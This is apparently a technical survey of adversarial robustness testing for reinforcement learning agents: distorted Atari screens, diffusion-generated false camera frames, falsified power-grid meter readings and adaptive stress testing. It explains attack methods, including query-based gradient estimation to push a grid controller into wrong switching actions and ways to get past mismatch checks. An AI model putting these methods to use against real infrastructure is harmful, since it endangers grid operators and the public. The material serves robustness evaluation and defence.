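A limit on how much each pixel can change excludes some everyday changes to the camera images an agent works from. Suppose a loose bolt lets a car's camera tilt by one degree. The road is as readable as before, but some pixels along the edges between white lines and dark asphalt switch from dark to bright. An adversary that can change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels could not produce the tilted image, nor could it erase a pedestrian who is 100 levels darker than the road.

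An l2 limit can allow changes that an l-infinity limit forbids. Suppose the ball in Pong covers 8 pixels and is 0.4 brighter than the background on a 0-to-1 scale. Moving it changes 16 pixels by 0.4 each, an l2 distance of 1.6. Changing all 7,056 pixels of an 84-by-84 frame by 8/255 gives an l2 distance of 2.6. An l2 limit of 2.6 would therefore let the adversary move the ball, while an l-infinity limit of 8/255 would not.

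Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) argue in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* that no pixel norm matches what people notice. They asked participants to increase a change to a photograph until they could just see it, and analysed the 42 who passed attention checks. The median participant noticed a change to 288 red values at 62 levels when the values were scattered over a picture of a cat, but at 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. At any given level, the two changes have the same size under every pixel norm, so none can explain the difference.

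### Natural distortions of Atari screens

Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applied six ordinary distortions to the screens of Atari agents. Each kept the same settings for a whole game and needed no access to the agent:

- Brightness and contrast: each pixel value s becomes αs + β.
- Median blur: each pixel takes the median value of the k-by-k square around it.
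- Rotation about the centre, by a few degrees.
- A shift of one or two pixels.
- A perspective change, measured by how far the furthest-moving corner travels.
- Compression artifacts, from discarding fine detail.

To measure visibility, Korkmaz used LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity). It feeds both images through a network trained for a task such as recognizing objects and compares the network's internal activations:

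d(s, ŝ) = Σₗ (1 / HₗWₗ) Σ over positions of ‖ wₗ ⊙ (yₗ(s) − yₗ(ŝ)) ‖²

Here yₗ is the normalized activations in layer l, Hₗ and Wₗ are that layer's height and width, and wₗ weights its channels. A small d means the network processes the two images similarly.

The table compares the distortions with Carlini and Wagner's optimized attack, which searches for the smallest pixel change that alters the agent's action. "Score lost" is the drop in score divided by the gap between the normal score and a fixed minimum for the game, averaged over ten runs.

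| Change | BankHeist: setting | Score lost | LPIPS | Pong: setting | Score lost | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner | – | 98.2% | 0.066 | – | 99.5% | 0.613 |
| Brightness and contrast | α = 1.2, β = 40 | 96.6% | 0.031 | α = 1.7, β = 40 | 100% | 0.219 |
| Median blur | 5 × 5 | 97.9% | 0.167 | 3 × 3 | 100% | 0.035 |
| Rotation | 1.4° | 99.7% | 0.052 | 3° | 99.0% | 0.102 |
| Shift | 1 and 1 pixels | 98.5% | 0.049 | 2 and 1 pixels | 100% | 0.246 |
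| Perspective | 1 | 99.8% | 0.040 | 3 | 99.6% | 0.014 |
| Compression | – | 98.0% | 0.024 | – | 96.2% | 0.251 |

Across all five games in the experiment, the distortion had a lower LPIPS than the optimized attack in 27 of 30 comparisons. A lower LPIPS does not make the distortions invisible, though Korkmaz claims they are. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* reproduces the three-degree rotation of Pong and says people can easily spot it. Neither paper tested whether people notice the distortions.

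### Did training against norm-limited noise help?

Korkmaz applied the same distortions to agents trained with two methods to resist norm-limited noise. SA-DDQN uses the smoothness penalty of Zhang and colleagues, and RADIAL penalizes overlap between the ranges that Q-values could take under noise within the limit. At the settings in the table, these agents mostly collapsed like ordinary ones. Blur was the main exception. In BankHeist, it reduced SA-DDQN's score by only 0.3%, compared with 98.3% for the ordinary agent.

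Korkmaz nevertheless concludes that ordinary agents are more robust, based on a second experiment that varied the strength of four distortions. When the brightness setting β was anywhere between 3.1 and 20, the specially trained agent's score collapsed while the ordinary agent's barely changed. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, a β of 3.1 brightens the screen by little more than 1% of that range. Korkmaz argues that optimized noise mostly adds fine detail, so training against it leaves agents vulnerable to changes in broad features such as brightness. Measurements of the distorted frames fit this explanation but do not test it directly.

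Later results are more mixed. The 2025 paper tested four of the distortions on Pong and Freeway. An agent with the smoothness penalty did at least as well as an ordinary one in six of eight comparisons. In Pong with changed brightness and contrast, it scored 11, while the ordinary agent scored −21. Resistance to pixel noise therefore does not predict resistance to natural distortions in either direction, so a tester has to measure both.

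### Generating a false frame

The distortions leave objects in the same positions relative to one another. The 2025 paper introduces SHIFT, an attack that changes what the scene contains. In its driving example, a car approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it, and the attack shows the car an empty crossing.

SHIFT produces frames with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images that can therefore turn pure noise into a new image in several steps. Before the attack, the adversary records frames and actions from the unattacked environment. It trains the diffusion model to produce the next frame from the last four frames and actions, but leaves out this history in 10% of training cases so that the model can also work without it. The adversary also trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds frames. Because the autoencoder is trained only on genuine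 frames, it rebuilds unfamiliar ones poorly.

At each attacked step, the adversary starts from random noise and repeats the following five times:

1. It estimates the noise in the image twice, once with the history and once without, and combines the two as Γ × (estimate with history) + (1 − Γ) × (estimate without). Γ rises from 0.3 to 0.8 over the five rounds, which pulls the frame toward one that could follow the history.
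2. It completes a draft frame s̃ and computes the gradient of Q(s, π(s̃)). This is the agent's own estimate of the return from taking, in the true state s, the action it would choose on seeing s̃. The adversary moves the image in the direction that lowers this value.
3. After removing some noise, it adjusts the image to reduce the autoencoder's rebuilding error.

The adversary needs the agent's policy and Q-values, and the true state at every step. A new agent in the same environment does not require a new diffusion model.

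SHIFT has two versions, which generate frames from different histories. SHIFT-O uses the true history, so its frames stay close to reality, but an object may vanish between one frame and the next. SHIFT-I uses the frames the agent has already seen, including false ones, and builds an imaginary episode that can drift far from the real one. In the driving example, SHIFT-I shows the car already past the crossing.

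Strong guidance in the second step makes the attack more effective but the frames less realistic. *DPAC* (Lee, Lee et al., 2025) describes the same trade-off for diffusion models in general, where guided sampling often reaches its target but image quality falls as departures from the model's normal path add up.

SHIFT takes about 0.2 seconds to generate a frame, compared with 0.02 for PGD. The SHIFT paper describes this as fast enough for real-time use. That is true for slower controllers, but an Atari agent running at normal speed makes about three decisions in 0.2 seconds.

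### Results against defended agents

The team tested an ordinary DQN agent and five defended ones. SA-DQN, WocaR-DQN and CAR-DQN change how the agent trains. DP-DQN and DMBP use diffusion models to reconstruct the true frame from a four-step history. Yang and Xu (2024), in *DMBP*, designed that defense to handle sensor errors as well as attacks. The table gives average returns over ten runs in Freeway, where the agent crosses a busy road, and in the driving simulator AirSim:

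| Agent | Freeway: SHIFT-O | Freeway: SHIFT-I | AirSim: SHIFT-O | AirSim: SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (34.1 and 40.3 without attack) | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| SA-DQN | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| WocaR-DQN | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

In Pong, every agent scored within half a point of the minimum of −21 under SHIFT-I. On a motorway task, an agent with DMBP earned 22.5 without an attack, 16.8 under the maximal action difference attack, 4.4 under SHIFT-O and 2.5 under SHIFT-I. In Freeway, SA-DQN and WocaR-DQN ended only 43% and 41% below the unattacked DQN agent, so the paper's summary that SHIFT cuts returns by more than half is too strong for that game.

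The team also limited the attack to the 25% of steps where the agent's Q-values differ most between actions. Under SHIFT-O, the agent sees true frames at all other steps, and its return with DMBP in Freeway rose to 31.0. SHIFT-I still shows imagined frames at the other steps, but without guidance toward bad actions. Less guidance made SHIFT-I more damaging in Freeway, where the return with DMBP was 19.2 with guidance at every step, 14.6 at 25% of steps and 13.8 at 15%.

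This suggests that much of the harm in Freeway comes from hiding the real game from the agent, whatever it sees instead. A matched control would show the agent unguided generated frames or a recording of another episode. The paper tests neither, so we can't tell from its comparisons how much harm the optimization adds.

### How realistic are the frames?

The realism scores come from Freeway, with DP-DQN as the target. For rebuilding error and LPIPS, lower is better:

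| Attack | Return | Rebuilding error | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, limit 1/255 | 30.0 | 3.45 | 0.0018 |
| PGD, limit 15/255 | 29.0 | 4.36 | 0.1669 |
| Rotation by 1° | 27.2 | 6.41 | 0.0351 |
| Shift by 1 pixel | 26.8 | 9.32 | 0.0741 |
| SHIFT-O | 21.8 | 1.02 | 0.0008 |
| SHIFT-I | 10.6 | 1.05 | 0.0175 |

SHIFT's rebuilding error is low partly because the attack adjusts each frame to reduce the error of the same autoencoder. A detector that flagged unusually low errors might even catch SHIFT. Genuine frames probably have errors near 3.4 too, because PGD with a limit of 1/255 moves an 84-by-84 frame by an l2 distance of at most 0.33.

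Two of the detectors in the paper measure how much the image changes between successive frames, and both missed SHIFT, as well as the small rotation and shift. A third, designed to detect diffusion-generated images, flagged more than 95% of ordinary generated frames but under 5% of SHIFT's. Its training data included no SHIFT frames, but a defender who knew about the attack could add them.

### Has a deceived agent made a mistake?

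When a car's camera feed wrongly shows an empty crossing, driving on is arguably the right response. If so, a resulting collision reveals a problem with the feed rather than with the driving policy.

A calculation can separate the two. Suppose a pedestrian is on the crossing one time in ten, and the loss is 1 for braking and 100 for a collision. With an accurate camera, the car brakes only for pedestrians, and its average loss is 0.1 per crossing. If an adversary erases every pedestrian from the images, a car that trusts the camera has an average loss of 10. A car that always brakes has a loss of 1, and no policy that relies on this camera alone can do better. The attack therefore adds 9.9 to the loss of the car that trusts the camera, of which 0.9 is unavoidable without other evidence and 9 is due to the policy.

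Even those 9 count as mistakes only if the car had reason to expect the attack. Always braking is a better policy than trusting the camera only when the adversary erases more than about 9% of pedestrians. Below that rate, trusting the camera is better, even though it will sometimes lead to a collision.

Natural distortions usually leave the necessary information in the image, so the policy is at fault when an agent fails under them. SHIFT confirmed this for Pong, where the agent scored 20 out of 21 under the three-degree rotation after DMBP's diffusion model was fine-tuned on rotated frames. Blur, however, can remove that information. A 5-by-5 median blur deletes any object that covers fewer than 13 of the 25 pixels in each square, which would include Pong's 8-pixel ball. In BankHeist, SA-DDQN kept nearly all of its score under the blur, so enough information must have survived.

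SHIFT-O falls in between. A pedestrian who vanishes between frames is evidence of tampering, but only to an agent that remembers the previous frame. In these tests, only the two diffusion-based defenses received more than one frame at a time. They held up better against SHIFT-O than against SHIFT-I in both environments in the table and in Pong and Doom. Memory apparently helps more when a false frame contradicts the earlier frames than when all the earlier frames are false too.

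If an imaginary episode is fully consistent, a policy that has only the camera can do no more than act cautiously. SHIFT-I's episodes may not be quite that consistent, because it ignores the agent's latest action when generating a frame. For example, a driving agent could brake and then see the car speed up, which would be a clue that the frames are false.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* does not answer the objection directly. It counts any loss of return as a successful attack and argues that the harm may be done before the agent detects that it was misled. It concedes that a single true frame would expose SHIFT-I if the agent saw it in time. This suggests a second sensor as the remedy, whereas failures under rotation or changed brightness call for better training.

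### Setting a budget

SHIFT has no fixed limit on how much it can change a frame. Its guidance strength, which the team set separately for each environment and sometimes for each defense, only adjusts the balance between realism and damage to the agent. A tester who wants to report robustness within a given limit would have to reject every frame that exceeds that limit.

Field data can set the limit for natural distortions. If a fleet's cameras stay within 0.8 degrees of level 99% of the time, 0.8 degrees is a defensible limit on rotation, and it would exclude every rotation Korkmaz used. Lighting can't be measured with a single number, so *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) trained a generative model on about a thousand real scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions. The model turns a short list of numbers into a lighting change, and the adversary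 searches over those numbers within a fixed radius. On a task of labelling materials in images, training against this adversary gave 35.4% accuracy under the worst lighting, compared with 27.1% from training directly on the varied images.

A perceptual distance measures many kinds of image change with one number. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) used LPIPS to limit attacks and found that it had a correlation of 0.94 with human judgments when computed with AlexNet. But *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics* (2023) reports that imperceptible changes can overturn such a metric's judgments, so an adversary that optimizes against it may exploit its errors. A further problem for agents is that LPIPS measures how different the image looks overall, while the object that decides the right action may be tiny. In Freeway, the one-degree rotation has an LPIPS 44 times that of SHIFT-O, although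 the rotation leaves every car in its lane and SHIFT-O can add a car that does not exist.

Human judgment can address that if the tester asks the right question. Sen and colleagues measured when people notice a change, which matters if someone is watching the feed. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) measures how much distortion people can tolerate and still do the task. Its 2,000 participants tried to recognize cars under eight distortions, including frost, blur and low contrast, and the resulting ranges became requirements for the vision system. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) has people guide the search by picking the candidates that look most like the original, and reports that the search converges in a few rounds.

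For an agent, the tester could show people a short clip of the altered observations and ask what the agent should do next. If people choose the action that was right in the true scene and the agent doesn't, the policy is at fault. If they make the same choice as the agent and that choice leads to a crash, better training on the same camera is unlikely to prevent the crash.

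## Power grid control: three perturbation generators tested on one agent

A power grid controller receives a list of meter readings, any of which can be wrong while the rest are right. For *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025) wrote three programs that falsify such readings and tested them on the same controller. The programs do not change the simulated grid directly, so the power flows differ from normal only when the controller acts on a false reading.

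### The task

A transmission line overheats if it carries too much current. Its loading ratio, ρ, is the current divided by the line's limit. According to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a ratio near 1 means the line is close to its thermal limit, and a persistent overload may disconnect it. The power then shifts to other lines, which can overload in turn until the grid blacks out. Congestion management means preventing these overloads.

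Tjhay and colleagues used Grid2Op, which typically simulates several days in five-minute steps. The controller mainly rewires substations. Each substation has two internal buses, and each of its lines, generators and loads can connect to either one. Moving a line to the other bus changes the route power takes, at no operating cost. According to *Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a substation with N connections has up to 2^N arrangements, so six connections allow up to 64.

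The test grid was the 14-bus network, a standard small example. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) lists 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads in Grid2Op's version.

The controller comes from *Managing power grids through topology actions* (2023), which builds on an entry to a 2020 Learning to Run a Power Network (L2RPN) competition. A search program finds useful switching actions, and a rule-based agent picks among them. A neural network learns to copy the rule-based agent, then improves through reinforcement learning.

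Tjhay and colleagues ran the controller through 35 test episodes, which is enough to reveal common failures. But a failure that occurs in one episode out of 100 has a 70% chance of not appearing in 35 episodes.

### The three generators

The random generator imitates faulty equipment:

1. It picks one value in the observation at random.
2. It replaces the value with zero or multiplies it by some factor.
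3. It keeps the fault in place for six steps on average, which is half an hour of grid time.

The gradient generator looks for the most harmful small change:

1. It queries the agent with slightly altered copies of the true observation and estimates how each value affects the agent's output.
2. It uses these estimates to run PGD, keeping each value within 10% of the true one.
3. It gives the final result to the agent.

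The learned generator is a second agent, trained by reinforcement learning in the same way as the adversaries for simulated robots:

1. It observes the grid and decides whether to interfere at this step.
2. If it interferes, it chooses what to alter and what the agent will receive instead.

Only the learned generator can delay a perturbation until a vulnerable moment, because the random generator does not use the state of the grid and the gradient generator treats each step separately.

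### Estimating a gradient from queries

The gradient generator does not need the agent's parameters. Chen, Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations*, had already attacked grid controllers in this way. If L(s) is a number that the adversary wants to lower, the slope for value i is approximately

ĝᵢ = [ L(s + h eᵢ) − L(s − h eᵢ) ] / 2h

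Here h is a small change, and eᵢ is a vector with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. To compute this finite-difference estimate, the adversary raises one value by h, lowers it by h from its original level, and compares the two outputs.

Suppose a line brings 100 MW into a substation, where 40 MW supplies a local load and 60 MW leaves on a second line. The controller prefers doing nothing to rewiring the substation by a margin of 0.5. The adversary wants to push the margin below zero, so that the controller rewires when it shouldn't. It changes each reading by 1% in both directions:

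| Reading | True value | Margin with reading 1% higher | Margin with reading 1% lower | Slope per MW | Value after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming line | 100 MW | 0.460 | 0.540 | −0.04 | 110 MW |
| Local load | 40 MW | 0.492 | 0.508 | −0.02 | 44 MW |
| Outgoing line | 60 MW | 0.506 | 0.494 | +0.01 | 54 MW |

For the incoming line, the slope is (0.460 − 0.540) / 2 = −0.04. PGD raises the first two readings and lowers the third. With steps of 2.5% and constant slopes, the margin falls to 0.365, 0.23, 0.095 and finally −0.04. At that point, all three readings are at the 10% limit and the controller changes its action.

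Estimating each slope takes two queries, so N values and K iterations need 2NK queries per decision, which came to 24 in the example. With one reading for each line, generator and load, the 14-bus network has 37 values, and ten iterations would take 740 queries. Grid2Op also supplies other values, such as voltages and switch positions. With 400 values, ten iterations would take 8,000 queries. Tjhay and colleagues report neither the number of inputs nor the number of PGD iterations, so readers can't work out how many queries their generator made per decision.

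Chen and colleagues needed less than half a second per step on average to generate perturbations, which is fast enough because a Grid2Op controller decides only every five minutes.

Chen and colleagues point out that only the signs of the estimates need to be right, because PGD doesn't use their magnitudes. If the adversary had estimated the incoming line's slope at −0.01 instead of −0.04, it would have taken the same step.

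A slope of zero is more of a problem. If the adversary sees the controller's chosen action but no scores, a 1% change usually won't change that action. Both queries then return the same result, and the search doesn't move. A rule that keeps the controller idle until some line passes a threshold would have the same effect. This is the masking problem described for the rounded policy in the first section.

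### Where the 10% limit comes from

Tjhay and colleagues take the 10% limit from *Vulnerability Assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning Models for Power System Topology Optimization* (2021), in which Zheng, Yan and colleagues searched for perturbations that minimize a controller's performance on a 14-bus and a 118-bus grid. Sharing the limit makes the two studies easier to compare, but an operator would still have to check it against the accuracy of its own meters.

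Other grid studies used different limits. Chen and colleagues used 5% on normalized readings. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (2026) used 0.1, to challenge the agent without creating unrealistic states.

A percentage limit also allows larger changes to larger readings. A line carrying 200 MW can appear to carry 20 MW more or less, but a 10 MW load can shift by only 1 MW. A reading of zero can't change at all, so the gradient generator can't make a line carrying no power appear to carry some.

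Staying within 10% also does not make the readings plausible. In the example, 100 MW entered the substation and 100 MW left it, but after the attack the readings show 110 MW entering and 98 MW leaving. Grid operators routinely run software that looks for such mismatches. Chen and colleagues say that a small perturbation can bypass these checks, but small size alone does not ensure it. The adversary would also have to keep the false readings consistent with one another, which rules out some of the changes PGD would otherwise make.

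### Measuring robustness and resilience

Tjhay and colleagues separate robustness, meaning how well the controller keeps working under perturbation, from resilience, meaning how it recovers after its performance drops. They use several measures because each one is incomplete.

**Lost reward** is the same measure as lost return in the earlier cases. It combines every kind of harm in one number, so a controller that operates badly for days can have the same lost reward as one that operates well and then suddenly causes a blackout.

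The number of **changed actions** measures how often a perturbed reading alters the controller's choice. The cleanest way to count them is to give the controller the true and perturbed readings at the same step and compare its two choices. Comparing two separate runs would overcount, because the grids are in different states after the first changed action. The count doesn't measure damage, since many changed actions are harmless but one at the wrong moment can black out the grid.

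**Survival time** is the number of steps before a blackout or the end of the episode. It does not measure how well the grid ran during those steps.

Total reward falls automatically when an episode ends early. If reward per action also falls, the controller was operating less efficiently even before the episode ended.

**Degradation time** is how long the reward falls after a disturbance, and **recovery time** is how long it then takes to return to normal. Suppose a controller normally earns 50 per five-minute step. After a false reading, its reward falls to 30 over 6 steps and returns to 50 over the next 12. The degradation time is 30 minutes, the recovery time is an hour, and the lost reward is about 180. A blackout has no recovery time, so if a tester averages only the disturbances that end in recovery, a controller that either recovers at once or blacks out will look very resilient.

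The ranking of attacks can change with the measure of damage. In the voltage-control study, FGSM reduced the agent's mean reward more than PGD did, but PGD caused substantially more voltage violations. An operator who cares most about safe voltages would consider PGD the stronger attack.

### What the three results show

| Generator | Permitted change | How it searches | Actions changed per 1,000 steps |
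|---|---|---|---|
| Random | one value, set to zero or rescaled | no search | 6.1 to 33.7 |
| Gradient | every value, by up to 10% | finite differences and PGD | 1.7 |
| Learned | values it selects, including zero and very large numbers | reinforcement learning | 53.4 |

The learned generator changed the controller's action about every 94 minutes of grid time, and the gradient generator did so about every two days. Under the learned generator, the controller's reward, survival time and reward per action all fell below 30% of normal.

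The table does not show that learning when to attack caused the damage, because the three generators were allowed to make changes of different sizes. For a line with a loading ratio of 0.95, the gradient generator can report anything from 0.855 to 1.045. The random generator can report zero, which makes a nearly overloaded line look unused. The learned generator can also report zero, or a number far beyond anything the controller encountered in training. Even an adversary with poor timing might do a lot of damage with changes that large.

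Zero readings also appear in *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026), where an adversary attacking one wind farm controller learned to make the back turbine's power rating read zero. Zeros are realistic, since a broken sensor may well report one. Very large numbers are easier to deal with because a simple range check would reject them.

The random generator's highest result is 5.5 times its lowest, while the learned generator changed only 1.6 times as many actions as the random generator did at its highest. Some of that remaining gap could come from the size or number of the perturbations.

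The gradient generator's low figure is also hard to interpret. The generator may have changed fewer actions than the random generator because of masked gradients, or because the random generator's perturbations were much larger. The controller may also be robust to perturbations of 10%, or the search may have been too short.

Similar attacks have worked on other grid controllers. Chen and colleagues attacked a Q-learning agent on an L2RPN task and compared the attack with random noise of the same l2 norm. Over 200 test samples, the agent's average reward was 202 without an attack, 169 with noise and 42 under attack. The agent was already weak, surviving only 18 steps on average without an attack. Its estimated values for its best actions were also almost equal, so a small perturbation could change its choice.

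The voltage-control test is more informative because it includes a controller that plans with an approximate physical model. On a 39-bus grid, the attack lowered that controller's average reward from −1.41 to −2.44 and a PPO agent's from −2.91 to −15.44. Since both faced the same task and limit, much of the PPO agent's loss probably came from its learned policy.

Tjhay and colleagues could have isolated the effect of timing by replaying the learned generator's false values at random steps, with the same number of perturbed steps per episode. They could also have made the learned generator comparable with the gradient one by restricting it to changes of 10%.

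### An opponent that disconnects real lines

Earlier robustness tests for grid agents attacked the grid itself. *Adversarial Training for a Continuous Robustness Control Problem in Power Systems* (Omnes, Marot and Donnot, 2020) describes the opponent from the 2020 L2RPN robustness competition. The opponent tests N-1, a long-standing rule of grid operation that requires the grid to keep working after losing any single component, such as a line or power plant.

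The opponent works as follows:

1. Once in every 24 hours, it picks a moment at random.
2. It picks one of ten lines at random, with a probability proportional to ρ/α, where ρ is the line's current loading ratio and α is its average one.
3. It disconnects the line for four hours, during which the agent cannot reconnect it.

It also has an attack budget that grows by a fixed amount at each step, and each attack costs 1.

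Dividing by α spreads the attacks across the grid. A line at 0.9 of its limit that usually runs at 0.9 gets a weight of 1, while a line at 0.6 that usually runs at 0.3 gets a weight of 2. The opponent is therefore twice as likely to cut the second line, although the first is closer to its limit. Omnes and colleagues wanted attacks that were dangerous but also varied and hard to predict. They did not train the opponent, so it does not search for an agent's weaknesses.

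They ran several agents under the rules of two competitions that differed mainly in whether there was an opponent. A score of 0 matches an agent that does nothing, and completing a scenario earns at least 80:

| Agent | Built for | Without opponent | With opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| rl_agnet | competition with opponent | 71.21 | 61.05 |
| binbinchen | competition with opponent | 63.97 | 52.42 |
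| lujixiang | competition with opponent | 73.73 | 45.00 |
| zenghsh3 | competition without opponent | 58.21 | 19.10 |

The agents built to face the opponent lost less, which suggests that practice against it helped. But only one strong agent came from the other competition, so Omnes and colleagues caution against a firm conclusion.

The controller that Tjhay and colleagues tested belongs to the same family as binbinchen, which lost only 18% of its score to the opponent that cuts lines. The versions, grids and measures differ, but there is a plausible explanation for the contrast. When the opponent cuts a line, the agent receives accurate readings of a damaged grid, including zero flow on the missing line. When a perturbation generator falsifies a reading, the agent may receive the same zero while the line is carrying its full load. A learned response to lost lines could therefore help the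 controller in the first case and do harm in the second.

Omnes and colleagues also measured how well an agent prepares for the loss of a line. At each step, they simulated disconnecting each attackable line in turn and scored the result 1 if no other line overloaded and 0 otherwise. They added up the scores, with 95% of the weight on the worst 20% of lines. With ten lines, one disconnection that scores 0 lowers the total by about 78% of the maximum and two lower it by 95%, whereas in a plain average each would lower it by 10%. Binbinchen did little better than a simple baseline on this measure. Omnes and colleagues suspect it relies on repairing the damage after an attack.

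Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, trained an opponent and gave it a matched control. Every opponent in their tests could cut a line every 50 steps and chose from the same set of lines. They excluded lines whose loss caused an immediate blackout, since no controller could have passed that test. The table gives the average number of steps that a competition-winning agent survived:

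| Opponent | 14-bus grid | Part of the 118-bus grid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 813 | 738 |
| Random line | 343 | 55 |
| Random, weighted by loading | 322 | 44 |
| Learned | 160 | 35 |

The learned opponent did the most damage on both grids, but the random one caused 72% as much loss of survival time on the 14-bus grid and 97% as much on the larger one. Most of the harm came from losing any line, and choosing the line well added the rest. All opponents attacked on the same schedule, so the experiment doesn't show how much an opponent would gain by choosing when to attack.

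Training the agent against the learned opponent raised its survival under that opponent from 46 steps to 333, while training against random disconnections lowered it to 24. The gain may be smaller than it looks, because Pan and colleagues did not train a new opponent against the improved agent.

A fixed opponent also gives agents a rule to exploit. The 2026 AI4RealNet challenge still used a fixed attack protocol that cancels an attack in a region if one of the region's attackable lines is already disconnected. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller that opens lines in advance and so faces fewer attacks. The controller completed 189 of 208 test scenarios, partly by opening lines in this way. A real attacker would not follow the rule. The paper proposes replacing the protocol with an attacker that adapts its timing and targets.

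### What European law and the ISO/IEC standard require

Tjhay and colleagues designed their framework with the EU AI Act in mind. The Act classifies AI as high-risk when it is used as a safety component in the supply of electricity. It is less clear whether this covers a congestion controller that only advises a human operator.

The text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Paragraph 4 requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate attacks and requires, where appropriate, measures against inputs designed to cause a mistake. The random generator produces the sort of fault that paragraph 4 describes, while the other two generators produce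 the sort of input that paragraph 5 describes.

Article 15 does not define "appropriate". It does not set a perturbation limit, a minimum survival time or a number of test episodes, or say whether an attack must adapt to the system. Developers must declare their system's accuracy in its instructions for use, but the paragraph that requires this does not mention robustness. The article leaves measurement methods to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in these provisions and aim to inform the standards that will supply the missing detail.

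The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. The National Law Review (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

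ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), is more precise but has a different purpose. It describes how to prove mathematically that a neural network has certain properties. One is stability, the extent to which the output stays the same when the inputs change. A stability criterion must hold for every input in a stated domain, so testing a set of examples is not enough.

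A perturbation test can't check every input. Even if each of 37 readings could only be 10% too high or 10% too low, a single grid state would have about 137 billion combinations. A formal proof would cover all of these and everything in between, but according to the standard, formal methods can have trouble scaling to large problems.

The standard requires developers to define the domain themselves, so it cannot be used to decide whether 10% is the right limit for a grid. For comparing networks by stability, it requires that the networks perform the same task and that the tester use the same domain and objective for each. Tjhay and colleagues compared generators rather than networks, but the same reasoning applies, and their three generators would not meet the same-domain condition.

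Stability is also not always desirable in a grid controller. When a line's loading rises from just below its limit to just above it, a good controller should change its action. The standard recommends stability for domains where the expected answer stays much the same, so a tester would have to exclude states close to a point where the right action changes.

The standard also defines reachability, which is whether an agent can reach a given set of states in its environment. For a grid, a reachability test could check whether any allowed sequence of false readings leads the controller to a state in which a line is overloaded. Unlike a stability check on a single decision, this test accounts for how each action affects later steps.

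## An aircraft taxiing by camera: searching for the likeliest failure

The adversaries described so far can use any perturbation within a fixed limit, however improbable. Adaptive stress testing (AST) drops this limit and searches for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. A disturbance is anything random that the tester controls in a simulation, such as sensor noise, wind or another driver's behaviour, so a perturbed observation is one kind of disturbance.

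Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues developed the method in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* to test systems that tell pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships.

Testers rank failures by probability because they can almost always cause a failure of some kind. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the agent's lane at the last moment. No driver could avoid that collision, so finding it teaches the developer little.

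### Likelihood as a budget

Suppose a sensor's error at each step is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The log-likelihood of an error of kσ is −k²/2 plus a constant, so relative to no error at all, it costs k²/2 nats. Costs add up over an episode:

| Errors over 16 steps | Cost in nats | Within an l-infinity limit of 2σ? |
|---|---|---|
| One of 4σ, the rest zero | 4² / 2 = 8 | no |
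| Sixteen of 1σ | 16 × 1² / 2 = 8 | yes |
| Sixteen of 2σ | 16 × 2² / 2 = 32 | yes |

The single shock and the sixteen nudges are equally likely, but only the nudges are within the l-infinity limit. The third sequence is also within the limit, although it is about 26 billion times less likely than either of the others.

With independent Gaussian errors, the log-likelihood of a sequence of errors falls below its maximum by half the sequence's squared l2 length, measured in units of σ. Capping this drop at 8 nats therefore limits the l2 length to 4σ for the whole episode, which the adversary can use all at once or spread out. AST normally sets no cap and searches for the most likely failure. It scores a single sequence, whereas the illusory attacks described earlier limit how far the whole distribution of trajectories departs from normal.

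### The search as a decision process

AST trains or runs an adversary in a decision process of its own. The state is the state of the simulator, and the adversary's action is the disturbance x. Lee and colleagues reward it as follows:

- R_E, a bonus of zero or more, if the episode ends in failure
- −d if the episode ends without a failure, where d measures how close it came to one
- log p(x | s) at every other step

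Adding the log-likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among sequences that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest reward. The learned adversaries for simulated robots instead received the negative of the agent's reward. The distance d helps early in the search, before any sequence has ended in failure, because sequences that come closer to failure score higher.

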